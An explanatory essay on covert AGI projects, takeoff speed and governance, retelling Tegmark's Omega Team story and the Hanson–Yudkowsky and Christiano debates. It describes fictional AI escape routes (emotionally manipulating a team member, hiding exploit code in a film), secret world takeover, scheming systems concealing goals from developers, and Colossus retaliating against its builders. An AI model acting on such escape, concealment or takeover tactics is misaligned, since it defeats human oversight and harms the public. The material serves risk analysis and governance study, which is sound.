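# Secretly developed AGI in thought experiments about takeoff and governance

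## What a secret AGI project is, and who is kept in the dark

Writers on AI risk often imagine a small team, a large company or a government developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret. Popular-science authors have told this as a story, economists and computer scientists have modeled it mathematically, and policy researchers have played it out in war games and tried to design treaties to prevent it.

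In all these covert AGI scenarios, someone develops AGI, someone else with a stake in the outcome does not know, and for a while the developer acts on knowledge that the other party lacks. A covert project is the organised effort at the centre of such a scenario, whoever runs it. Economists call the imbalance an information asymmetry, which exists when one party knows something that matters to another party's decisions and the other does not. The missing knowledge in a covert AGI scenario would change what someone does, whereas most people would act no differently if they knew what a given laboratory did last week.

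### AGI and the speed of its improvement

Most of these scenarios require AGI in a strong sense, meaning an AI system at least as good as the best humans at all cognitive tasks. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, gives nearly the same definition. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit research group that also wrote the scenario AI 2027. A superintelligence is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

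Many authors use a less demanding definition of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a system with a well-educated adult on ten cognitive abilities, each worth 10% of the score. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of that year, scored 57%. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) records speculation, including from Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI.

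What a secret AGI project is hiding depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI means competence at most paid work, the public may get it through an ordinary product launch while a system that outperforms the best experts at everything remains unannounced. Sarma and colleagues report that in war games RAND ran in 2024, participants' policy recommendations also varied dramatically with their definition of AGI, and with the lead time they thought they had.

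Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes days to months, and a slow one takes years or longer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses different ranges in his book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of one chapter, he defines a slow takeoff as taking decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A three-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition, though many people would now call it slow.

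The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is an intelligence explosion: accelerating progress that arises when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Bostrom expresses the idea as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. While humans supply the effort, optimisation power grows about as fast as a project can hire people and buy machines. Bostrom calls the point after which the system drives most of its own improvement the "crossover". Past that point, each gain in ability adds to the effort available for the next, though growth could still stall if recalcitrance rose just as quickly.

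Ordinary companies are far from crossover. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google as an example. If Google makes web search 10% faster, and its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, which barely speeds up the next improvement. If Google's products did most of the thinking and organising at Google, the same 10% improvement would make the staff almost 10% more productive.

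Every employee of a secret project might leak it, so automating research can help with secrecy as well as speed. The AI Futures Project expects an AGI project to need fewer people than earlier secret efforts such as Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China.

A lead that grows fast enough may become a decisive strategic advantage, which would let one actor dominate all others if it chose. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could produce such an advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. He imagined an abrupt jump in the importance of AI research, after which a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might have 90%. Christiano thought this was fairly unlikely and that clearer communication could make it much less likely still, but secrecy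 hinders such communication.

### Inside and outside the developer

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is widely used in products, and when it has measurable effects on society. Covert AGI scenarios take place mostly after the capability exists but before it is widely used.

During that interval, the developer may already be using the system. Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the organisation that made it, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the subject, predicts that the most advanced future systems will run first inside the companies that develop them. Some will be released later, but others may only ever be used internally, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out.

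Authors disagree about whether a model counts as internally deployed only if customers cannot use it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject that condition. They count any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. They reason that a model on public sale can still damage its successor if it writes the successor's training code.

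Unreleased models matter most for covert projects, and the useful measure is the internal–public gap. This is the difference, in capability or in months, between the best model a developer uses internally and the best one the public can use. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for about six months before releasing it. The AI Futures Project guessed in 2025 that the typical delay between a frontier capability first existing and being announced was three to nine months. The gap can grow in capability while staying the same in months. If AI systems took over the research and progress ran five times faster, a six-month gap would contain as much progress as thirty months did before.

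A developer can also widen the capability gap while still releasing products. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their largest models internal and sell cheaper models distilled from them, meaning trained to imitate them. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public deployment. The sample is small, and it shows only what researchers expect companies to do.

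A model can be unreleased without being secret. Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model before release, as Charnock and colleagues note, so outsiders knew roughly what it could do before they could use it. A project is covert only if some people do not know about the gap between its internal and public systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of public release, because when a company's best systems speed up its research, decisions that no outsider can examine determine which products it releases later and when.

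### Who builds it

The smallest secret AGI projects in this literature are run by a handful of people, like the Omega Team in Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. A small team has few members who might reveal the project, but it has to get computing power and money without explaining why it needs them.

A company has an innocent reason for silence, since firms routinely protect trade secrets, and it can run a covert AGI project in data centres that everyone knows exist. AI 2027 describes such a company. A company's secrecy may begin without any decision to deceive, when it keeps postponing a launch.

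States can classify an AGI project and impose criminal penalties for leaking. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines a case in which the US government merges AGI development into a single project under its direct control. It takes no position on whether this will happen and notes that experts disagree about how likely it is. A government could announce such a project and conceal only its progress.

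A state that has signed a treaty against AGI development would find it harder to hide a project, because others are actively looking for one. The leading example is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040. Such a deal depends on verification, which means checking that the other parties keep to the agreement. Inspectors would naturally check AI chips, since most of them are in enormous data centres with conspicuous power supplies. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay about the scenario, estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A cheating state might be able to use the other 1.5%. Analysts usually measure chip stocks in H100-equivalents (H100e), and one H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Out of every million H100e, 1.5% is 15,000.

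### Who does not know

A description of a project as secret is incomplete unless it says from whom. The AI Futures Project observes that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from the US Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Not knowing about an AGI project would take different options away from each party.

| Who does not know | What they might do if they knew |
|---|---|
| The public | Protest, or press for new laws |
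| The government, or one branch of it | Regulate the project, cut its funding or take it over |
| Rival companies and states | Race harder, steal the model or sabotage the work |
| Treaty partners | Demand inspections, or resume their own development |
| The project's own staff | Look for flaws, refuse to take part or alert outsiders |
| The developers, when the AI hides what it does | Retrain the system, restrict it or switch it off |

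A project's leaders can tell some of these parties and not others. The AI Futures Project expects the heads of an AGI company to tell the White House but not the public, for tactical reasons. A president who first hears of the project from a whistleblower may shut it down, while one who has known for months and helped tighten security is more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. On this account, government involvement could make a project more secret from everyone else. This is a prediction about motives, and a president might well react differently, but it shows why the government's knowledge of a project is weak reassurance if only a few officials have it.

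Most employees would also be kept in the dark. In the essay's forecast, a few teams would work in a sealed-off part of the company, with perhaps a few dozen people responsible for working out whether the newest systems are trustworthy.

Sometimes even the developers do not know what goals their AI system is pursuing. *AI Behind Closed Doors* considers scheming systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend and conceal this from them. No human has to conspire for this to happen. The company could publish everything it believes about its model and still mislead the public, because its own beliefs are false.

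Human secrecy would make this kind of concealment harder to detect. The AI Futures Project estimates that opening the strongest models to outside researchers would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the search for hidden misalignment (a mismatch between a system's goals and those its makers intended). The range is so wide that it is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. The group concedes that openness would let hostile actors learn some things sooner, but it expects China's government to find out through spying in any case.

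### Three questions for the evidence

A reader can examine any kind of evidence about a covert project by asking how fast the project could advance unseen, who would control it, and who could notice in time to act.

An estimate of how quickly outsiders would detect a secret AGI project is of little use without an estimate of takeoff speed. Suppose they discover an AGI six months after it first runs. If takeoff lasts five years, they have four and a half years left to respond. If it lasts four months, they find out two months after the system has gone far beyond human ability.

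The chance of detection also depends on how the builder works. The AI Futures Project grants that it would be hard to conceal an AGI that had to learn from millions of conversations with customers, but it thinks secrecy will be feasible if AGI comes within a few years. Interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* named other pressures towards disclosure: the profit from selling a capable model, insiders who leak milestones, and a culture of boasting.

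*AI Behind Closed Doors* distinguishes systems open to a whole company from those that only selected teams, only the leadership, or only other AI systems can use. A chief executive who alone can instruct an AGI has more control over it than one who shares access with two thousand engineers.

### Thought experiments, forecasts and plans

In a thought experiment, the author stipulates a situation and works out what would follow. The author can assume that a team has built AGI and that nobody has noticed, much as a physics teacher assumes a frictionless surface, without estimating how likely this is. A critic therefore has to show that the conclusion does not follow, or that it follows only because of some convenient detail, such as a staff that never leaks. A good thought experiment can show which assumptions a danger requires, but not that those assumptions are true.

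A forecast is a claim about what will happen, often with a date or a probability, and events can refute it. AI 2027 is a forecast in narrative form, so it is easy to confuse with fiction. The distinction is not entirely sharp. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for plausible and serious AGI forecasts without first agreeing on the odds, as military planners do with contingencies. They also say science fiction has some value in predicting sharp breaks from trend, and give cyberspace as an example.

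A plan is a claim about what people *should* do. The AI Futures Project calls AI 2040 "a recommendation, not a prediction", and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports its authors' view that people cannot stave off superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The objection that governments will probably ignore such a plan matters only if the chance of their adopting it is too small to be worth pursuing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises more suitable objections, arguing that attempting the plan would fail to achieve its authors' goals and would destroy other things the critic values.

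Every plan relies on forecasts. AI 2040, for example, needs a reasonable estimate of what a cheating state could do with the chips that inspectors miss. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that its team's intuitions about covert projects differed and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

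## A fictional example: Max Tegmark's Omega Team

The physicist Max Tegmark opens *Life 3.0* (2017), his popular book about the future of AI, with a short story in which a secret team inside a technology company builds a superintelligence and uses it to take over the world. The magazine Nautilus reprinted most of the story as *The Last Invention of Man*. In *AGI achieved internally*, the AI commentator Alan Thompson (2023) republished it with notes and a menu that lets readers replace the fictional team with OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Tegmark gives dates, prices and growth rates for most steps, so readers can check the plan's arithmetic and whether it could stay secret.

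### From a weekend retreat to world government

The Omega Team works for a company that sells narrow AI products. Colleagues see the Omegas as dreamers who are decades away from general AI, an impression the team has carefully encouraged. The team has nearly finished Prometheus, a system that lags far behind people in many areas, such as social skills, but is very good at programming AI systems. The Omegas chose this speciality because they accept the mathematician Irving Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion.

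At 9 a.m. on a Friday, the Omegas set Prometheus to redesigning itself. It runs on a private computer cluster that has no internet connection but holds a copy of much of the web. Prometheus is slightly worse than the Omegas at programming AI, but so much faster that it soon does thousands of person-years of work. It finishes version 2.0 by 10 a.m. Version 5.0, at 2 p.m., far exceeds the team's performance targets, and by nightfall Prometheus has reached version 10.0.

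That evening the team starts making money on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace where anonymous workers do small jobs such as transcribing recordings. Prometheus can do about half the kinds of job. It writes a small program for each of these, and the Omegas run the programs on computers rented from Amazon, using thousands of worker accounts they had opened under false names. Prometheus is not yet AGI when the project starts earning money, since it still can't do the other half of the jobs.

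By Sunday night Prometheus has made an animated film good enough to move some of the Omegas to tears. The following Friday they open a streaming site, where the first episode is free and each later one costs 49 cents. The site takes in $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three months.

The Omegas spend some of this money on data centres around the world, which they own through shell companies. They also hire scientists and engineers to build the better computer hardware that Prometheus designs. Within two years this hardware is far ahead of anyone else's, and they use it only to upgrade Prometheus. Meanwhile, companies that seem unrelated but are all controlled by the Omegas amaze the public with new batteries, solar panels and cancer drugs.

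The Omegas gain political power through news channels, which they start within a year of the launch. The channels carry no ads, lose money on purpose and pay journalists very well. After about two years, when viewers trust these channels more than any others, the Omegas begin using them to promote seven slogans, including democracy, tax cuts, free trade and open borders. Most of the seven weaken national governments. Prometheus picks the candidates who win elections on this platform. A Humanitarian Alliance funded by Omega companies takes over more and more public services until it is in effect a world government. Tegmark does not reveal what the Omegas want to do with it.

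At each stage the team deceives a different group of people.

| Group | What they believe | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| Families and friends | The team is on a corporate retreat | The team is launching Prometheus |
| MTurk customers | People are doing their tasks | Prometheus' programs are doing them |
| Viewers and journalists | Independent producers, many in poor regions, make the films | Prometheus makes them |
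| Data-centre staff | They run an ordinary cloud-computing business | Their machines work for Prometheus |
| Hired scientists | Colleagues at other sites write the research reports | Prometheus writes them |
| Voters | Many independent companies and channels happen to agree | The Omegas control them all |

Thousands of people end up working for the project without knowing that it exists. Hiring more employees need not make the secret harder to keep, because the number of people who know can stay small while the workforce grows. The risk is that someone will deduce the secret from separate clues. In the story, commentators begin to suspect that the media company has a powerful AI, and the Omegas respond with a disinformation campaign and hire human screenwriters as cover.

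### How fast the money grows

On MTurk, the Omegas earn more than two dollars for each dollar they spend on cloud computing, and customers pay after about eight hours. If they reinvest everything, their money doubles every eight hours. The hourly growth rate r is therefore given by:

(1 + r)^8 = 2, so r ≈ 0.09, or 9% an hour

The team's money doubles three times a day, so it multiplies by eight each day. Tegmark remarks that an ordinary investor might be pleased with 9% a year.

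Tegmark does not say how much money the Omegas start with, but a small sum would be enough. At this rate, $18,000 on Friday evening becomes $144,000 on Saturday evening and about $1.15 million on Sunday evening. The second day's profit is about $1 million, which matches the story. A group of well-paid engineers could probably raise $18,000 without asking their company for it.

The team then stops at about $1 million a day because it is starting to run out of tasks on MTurk and cannot earn more there without attracting attention. If it could have kept going, $1 million would have grown to about $4 billion in four more days.

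Computer games look like the best next step. The Omegas expect Prometheus to design a hit in 24 hours with $1 million of computing. They consider $250 million a reasonable target because the real game *Skyrim* earned over $400 million in its first week in 2011. Turning $1 million into $250 million takes about eight doublings. With one day to make the game and seven to sell it, the money would double about once a day, or grow about 3% an hour. This is slower growth than on MTurk, but the games market is far larger, and the Omegas think they could reach $10 billion before long by releasing several games a day.

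They choose films instead, and growth slows. Daily income rises from $1 million to $10 million in about five weeks, doubling roughly every ten days. The next tenfold rise takes two months, doubling about every eighteen days. Growth is still very fast for a business, but dozens of times slower than in the first weekend.

### What secrecy and confinement cost

The Omegas repeatedly turn down money to stay secret, because the most profitable thing a covert project can do is often also the most conspicuous. They could use Prometheus to hack into companies and trade on inside information, but decide that the profit is not worth the attention. They make cartoons because live-action films would raise questions about who the actors were. They keep the world's best computer hardware to themselves, partly to avoid helping competitors.

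The Omegas also want to keep Prometheus from escaping, since they do not know how its goals will change as it improves itself. They run its programs inside "Pandora's Box", a simulated computer with almost no connection to anything else. For example, a transcription program in the box receives one audio file and returns one text file. The team then wipes the box's memory so the program cannot learn from one job to the next.

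A computer game cannot run in such a box, because it needs full use of the customer's machine. A cybersecurity specialist on the team points out that a game could give Prometheus a way out, and the Omegas also worry that a curious customer might find the box and investigate it. For now, they give up games and the rest of the software market, which is worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Films and text seem safer because people can understand them.

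Confining Prometheus also makes the project harder to keep secret, so a team that cared less about safety would have had an easier time staying hidden. The Omegas will not let Prometheus control robot factories, so they have to hire scientists to build what it designs, and someone at any of the laboratories might become suspicious. Confinement also slows growth, which means the secret has to last longer. Tegmark later calls the takeover "glacial" by Prometheus' standards and says that a faster one would have given others less chance to stop it.

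### What has to go right

Later in the book, Tegmark looks for flaws in his own story. The economist Robin Hanson does so less sympathetically in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias. The Omega Team's plan depends on a takeoff within a day on one private cluster, no close rival, loyal members, no leaks and an AI that stays confined.

Hanson objects most strongly to the takeoff. Prometheus learns to do paid work without vast amounts of hardware or large records of how people did the same tasks. This would require a simple way of becoming more intelligent in general that one small team finds and nobody else does. Human students mostly learn specific skills and are notoriously bad at applying them elsewhere. The nearest precedent Hanson can think of is the human ability to talk, reason and copy one another, and people who had it took roughly a million years to dominate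 the planet.

Developments in AI since 2017 give some support to both men. Thompson notes that GPT-4 was general, whereas Prometheus is still narrow on its first weekend. GPT-4 therefore showed that one system can learn many different skills. But companies needed enormous data centres and vast quantities of text to build such systems. If AGI requires that much hardware, or if takeoff lasts for years, the Omegas cannot surprise the world with a superintelligence after a weekend's work. They would have to raise money and buy chips long before Prometheus earned anything, and outsiders would have time to notice.

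Competitors would also have time to catch up, which would ruin the Omegas' financial plan. Tegmark points out that if several companies could automate MTurk tasks, the price of those tasks would fall almost to nothing. Even a modest profit would not be enough, because if each dollar of computing earned $1.05 instead of $2, the team's money would take nearly five days to double. In reality, separate companies have released some of Prometheus' abilities to the public. Thompson's notes mention ElevenLabs' automatic voice dubbing and an episode of *The Flintstones* generated by Microsoft, both in 2023. With rivals this close, the Omegas might still become rich, but Tegmark's story would no longer explain how they come to dominate everyone else.

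The Omegas' chief executive warns them that powerful governments would do almost anything to stop the project or steal its code, so the team's loyalty matters. If one member talked, the Omegas would probably lose control of Prometheus, though the world might not be any safer. Tegmark imagines armed federal agents raiding the company and putting Prometheus to work for the government. The agents might even be impostors working for another country or a competitor. But perfect loyalty is also dangerous if the chief executive has secretly had goals like Hitler's or Stalin's all along, because the idealists who obey him would then be helping to build a dictatorship.

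Outsiders might discover the project even if nobody betrays it. Tegmark thinks that hiding something so large from state surveillance would have been hard in 2017 and may get harder as AI improves. The story's fake film studios are in places like Yakutsk, in Siberia, where most journalists would not bother to go, but one who did would find marketing staff and no studio. The Omegas need secrecy only until nobody is strong enough to stop them. Discovery in the first month could end the project, but after three years they own the most trusted news channels and have many politicians in their debt.

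Tegmark considers it "highly likely" that Prometheus would escape. He compares it to an adult locked up by five-year-olds who ask for help. Even if the adult wants to help them, the quickest way to do so is to get out of the cell. In one version, Prometheus imitates the dead wife of Steve, a team member, and persuades him to connect her old laptop to its terminal. In another, it hides code in a film to exploit a bug in a customer's video player. The Omegas cannot check everything Prometheus produces, and they cannot ask outside experts to help without revealing what they have.

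If Prometheus escapes, the Omegas no longer control the outcome, but the rest of the plot still works. It moves faster, because Prometheus starts selling the computer games that the Omegas were afraid to sell. The takeover is then hidden from the Omegas as well as the public.

The 1970 film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* drops the assumption that there is no close rival. In it, the United States builds a supercomputer to manage its nuclear weapons. According to the magazine Strange Horizons, Colossus develops at an exponential rate and contacts a similar Soviet system that the Americans had never heard of. Dodecahedron Books' *The Movie Colossus, the Book Super-intelligence and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compares this growth to the fast takeoff in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. When the two governments cut the link, the machines retaliate with nuclear missiles, and they end the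 film ruling as a single entity, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Colossus, the Forbin Project*. Colossus does not need to make money or win elections, because its builders have already given it weapons. A close rival might prevent one company or country from dominating the others, but the film suggests that it would not keep humans in charge if the rival AIs cooperated.

### Can a story be evidence?

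Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thinks people should not draw conclusions about the future from fiction. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he points out that a novelist has to choose one course of events, however uncertain the real future is. He parodies a story that keeps the uncertainty by giving its hero a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability and an iron crowbar with 20%. In Tegmark's prelude, for example, Prometheus stays in its box throughout, although Tegmark thinks it would probably get out.

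Authors also choose events that make a good story. Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's observation that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct, because this would not be much fun to watch, even though it may be more probable than heroes defeating an invasion. Writers have a similar reason to let a fictional covert project stay secret, since Tegmark's story could not have continued if a colleague had exposed the Omegas on the first Saturday. The Omegas' years of secrecy are therefore no evidence that a real project would stay secret that long.

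Yudkowsky worries even more about what a story makes people overlook. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has singled out one possibility among a vast number, without any evidence that it deserves the attention. People do not believe the film, but they use it as if it were a historical example. Yudkowsky caught himself doing this when someone cited a Vernor Vinge character as evidence about brain–computer interfaces. He objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about someone who did not exist. A reader of *Life 3.0* might similarly watch for a small team with a private cluster and pay too little attention to a famous company that keeps its best model to itself.

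Detailed stories are also more convincing than they should be. For any two events, the probability that both happen cannot be greater than the probability that one of them does:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

People often judge otherwise, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Yudkowsky describes several experiments on it in *Burdensome Details*, another essay from 2007. In 1981, 68% of participants thought President Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers *and* cut aid to local governments than to support unwed mothers. In 1982, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations. Their estimate was higher than a second group's estimate for a break in relations for any reason.

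In a third experiment, participants bet on a sequence of colours appearing somewhere in twenty rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can win only if the shorter one does. At any given point in the rolls, it is only two-thirds as likely because it needs one more green. People preferred it because its extra green made it look more typical of the die.

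The conjunction fallacy is most common when someone combines an unlikely claim with a likely one, and Tegmark's story does this often. MTurk, Amazon's cloud service and the sales figures for *Skyrim* are all real, which makes the whole plan sound practical, but they are not evidence that an AI could redesign itself by ten in the morning. If each of the plan's five main requirements had an 80% chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, the chance of meeting all five would be 0.8^5, or about 33%. At 50% each, it would be about 3%.

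Kaj Sotala, a researcher on AI risk, accepts this criticism of any single takeover story, but replies in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) that disaster could come about in any of several ways. His chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* includes cases in which an AI becomes dangerous well before it is superintelligent. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each would give a total chance of about 27%, since the chance of avoiding all three is 0.9^3, or 73%. This reply gives Tegmark's story only limited support. The story has several endings, in which the team, a dictator, a government or Prometheus takes control, but all of them start with the same rapid takeoff. If that takeoff has a 5% chance, the endings together cannot have more than 5%.

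Tegmark does not claim that his fastest scenarios are the most likely. He explores them because, unless people can show that these scenarios are *extremely* unlikely, they need to understand them well enough to take precautions. An improbable story can be useful because safety plans often rely on general claims, which one realistic counterexample is enough to refute. For example, a company might believe that an AI without an internet connection cannot break into outside computers. The film with hidden code is a good counterexample, because many popular video players have had bugs that let a video file run hidden code. The fake studios are a weaker counterexample, because they fool everybody only if, as Tegmark assumes, no determined journalist visits.

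A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias' *Burdensome Details* gave a similar defence of *Frankenstein*, arguing that the novel has almost no chance of coming true as written but makes its point more vividly than an abstract argument would. The commenter also warned that some people will mistake the fictional details for the point. Some readers of the Omega story, for example, might conclude that governments should monitor MTurk, when the more general lesson is that an AI able to do paid work online could pay for its own computing.

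## Arguments about takeoff speed: can a small hidden project outrun the world?

The Omega Team succeeds because Prometheus surpasses human ability in a day, before anyone outside can react. Whether a real project could do this depends on how quickly AI can improve itself, how much computing power that takes, and how close the nearest rival is.

Irving Good made the original argument for an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

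The argument includes no estimate of how long each redesign would take. If each took ten years, the owners would have a valuable invention, but everyone else would have plenty of time to copy it. A machine could also outperform any single engineer and still be slower than all the world's engineers together. Yudkowsky later framed the problem as "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much new ability a system gains from the ability it uses to improve itself.

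### The debate of 2008

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long series of blog posts, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a fast, local jump in capability. In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he expects the jump to take weeks or hours, and the resulting AI to quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he thought many people would improve many technologies, each building on the last, with no single moment when the change happened.

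Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools good for improving one another. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. Engelbart saw by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext. Yet the team never got far ahead of everyone else, even at making tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson argued that useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a big community of builders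 and users. If so, secrecy puts a hidden team at a disadvantage, because it can't ask that community for help.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect the size of the best competitor's lead. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. They shrink when firms need one another's products, share standards or find out what the others are doing. Our form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth, but the pioneers of farming and industry did not eliminate everyone else, and Hanson thinks the main reason is that information leaked. By this reasoning, better secrecy would make the winner's lead larger as well as harder to see.

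Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's case lacked the most important factor, because Engelbart's tools changed what his team could do but not the human brains doing the inventing. Evolution likewise produced cats, but they did not redesign evolution. An AI able to rewrite all of its own code would be improving the system that does the inventing.

He compared the difference to pushing a wheelbarrow. Someone who pushes it at a constant speed c covers a distance x that grows in a straight line. If the speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially:

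constant speed: dx/dt = c, so x = ct

speed proportional to distance: dx/dt = kx, so x = x₀e^(kt)

Yudkowsky expected an AI to take off once it understood itself well enough to make useful changes to itself. Below that threshold, it would be like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain.

Hanson objected that being able to change one's own code does not mean knowing how to change it well. He also thought Yudkowsky's theory fitted history badly, because it implied that human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did. Hanson estimated that all three sped it up by similar amounts.

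Engelbart's failure is good evidence that a head start on clever tools is not enough for a small project to outpace the world. It is weaker evidence about an AI that does the research itself, since such an AI could supply many of the small insights that Engelbart's team needed from other people.

### Bostrom's fraction and the size of a lead

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) expresses both sides of this dispute using the formula introduced earlier, in which the rate of improvement is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Past the crossover, the system supplies most of the optimisation power. Suppose this power equals cI, where I is the system's intelligence and c is a constant. The course of the takeoff then depends on whether further improvements get harder to find.

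| Recalcitrance | Rate of improvement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, R | dI/dt = cI/R | Intelligence doubles at regular intervals |
| Rises with intelligence, kI | dI/dt = c/k | Intelligence rises by the same amount each month |
| Falls with intelligence, k/I | dI/dt = cI²/k | Each doubling takes half as long as the one before |

Good's argument is compatible with every row. A machine that designs better machines might still improve slowly if each design were harder than the last.

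The fraction also shows why some fast projects are harder to hide than others. A project that improves quickly through enormous effort needs data centres, electricity and money on a scale that outsiders can see, while one that does so because the remaining problem is easy might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

Whether one project gains a decisive strategic advantage depends on how long takeoff lasts compared with the project's lead over its rivals. If takeoff lasts three weeks and the closest rival is six months behind, the leader finishes before the rival starts. With the same lead and a five-year takeoff, both projects are in takeoff together for most of that time. Bostrom therefore thought a fast takeoff was much more likely to leave one project in charge.

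A slow takeoff would probably produce several powerful systems, according to Cotton-Barratt and Ord of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Commercial developers would license copies of their AGI, and competitors would have time to catch up with their own. The existing balance of power might then stay roughly intact, at least in the short term, and a dangerous flaw in one system would matter less.

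### Why gradual progress leaves less room for surprise

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that a slow takeoff is more likely because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Someone would therefore build a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone built an incredibly intelligent one. The earlier AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the later one.

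Christiano's slow takeoff is fast by ordinary standards. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, compared with the world economy's usual 3% or so. In the fast scenario he was arguing against, growth jumps from 3% to 3,000% a year without a period of around 30% in between.

Governments would notice an economy growing by 19% a year, even if one laboratory hid its best model. The hidden model would also face stronger opposition. Prometheus competes with human film-makers and journalists, but in Christiano's world it would compete with AI systems slightly worse than itself, which rivals would already be using to make money, write software and defend their computers.

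A gradual takeoff could still be short. In a model built for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the researcher Tom Davidson estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year. Outsiders would have time to notice a four-year takeoff, but little time to negotiate a treaty.

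### Kokotajlo's reply, and his correction

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote AI 2040, assumed for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world.

His argument started from military history. New ships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and the Germany of 1939 could probably have beaten the entire world of 1910. A technological lead of about 30 years might therefore have been decisive during the industrial era. If everything happens 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is about four months to three years, and technology companies often lead their competitors by that much.

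Kokotajlo also thought an AI company could keep its lead. Britain failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but he argued that a company leaks fewer secrets than a whole economy. People would still leak and spy at roughly their present rate while research sped up. And a company could live on investors' money for years without selling anything that competitors might copy.

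One reader doubted this last point, arguing that if the economy were growing that fast, a company that sold nothing would soon have little money compared with companies that did sell. The same reader suggested that the company could sell the service and keep the method secret, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the booming economy to fund a secret project.

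A few months later he found a more serious mistake. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a company has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers 30 a year, so the company is three years ahead. If everyone's research speeds up tenfold, the rival needs less than four months to find the same 90 ideas. The company would then need a lead of 900 ideas to stay three years ahead.

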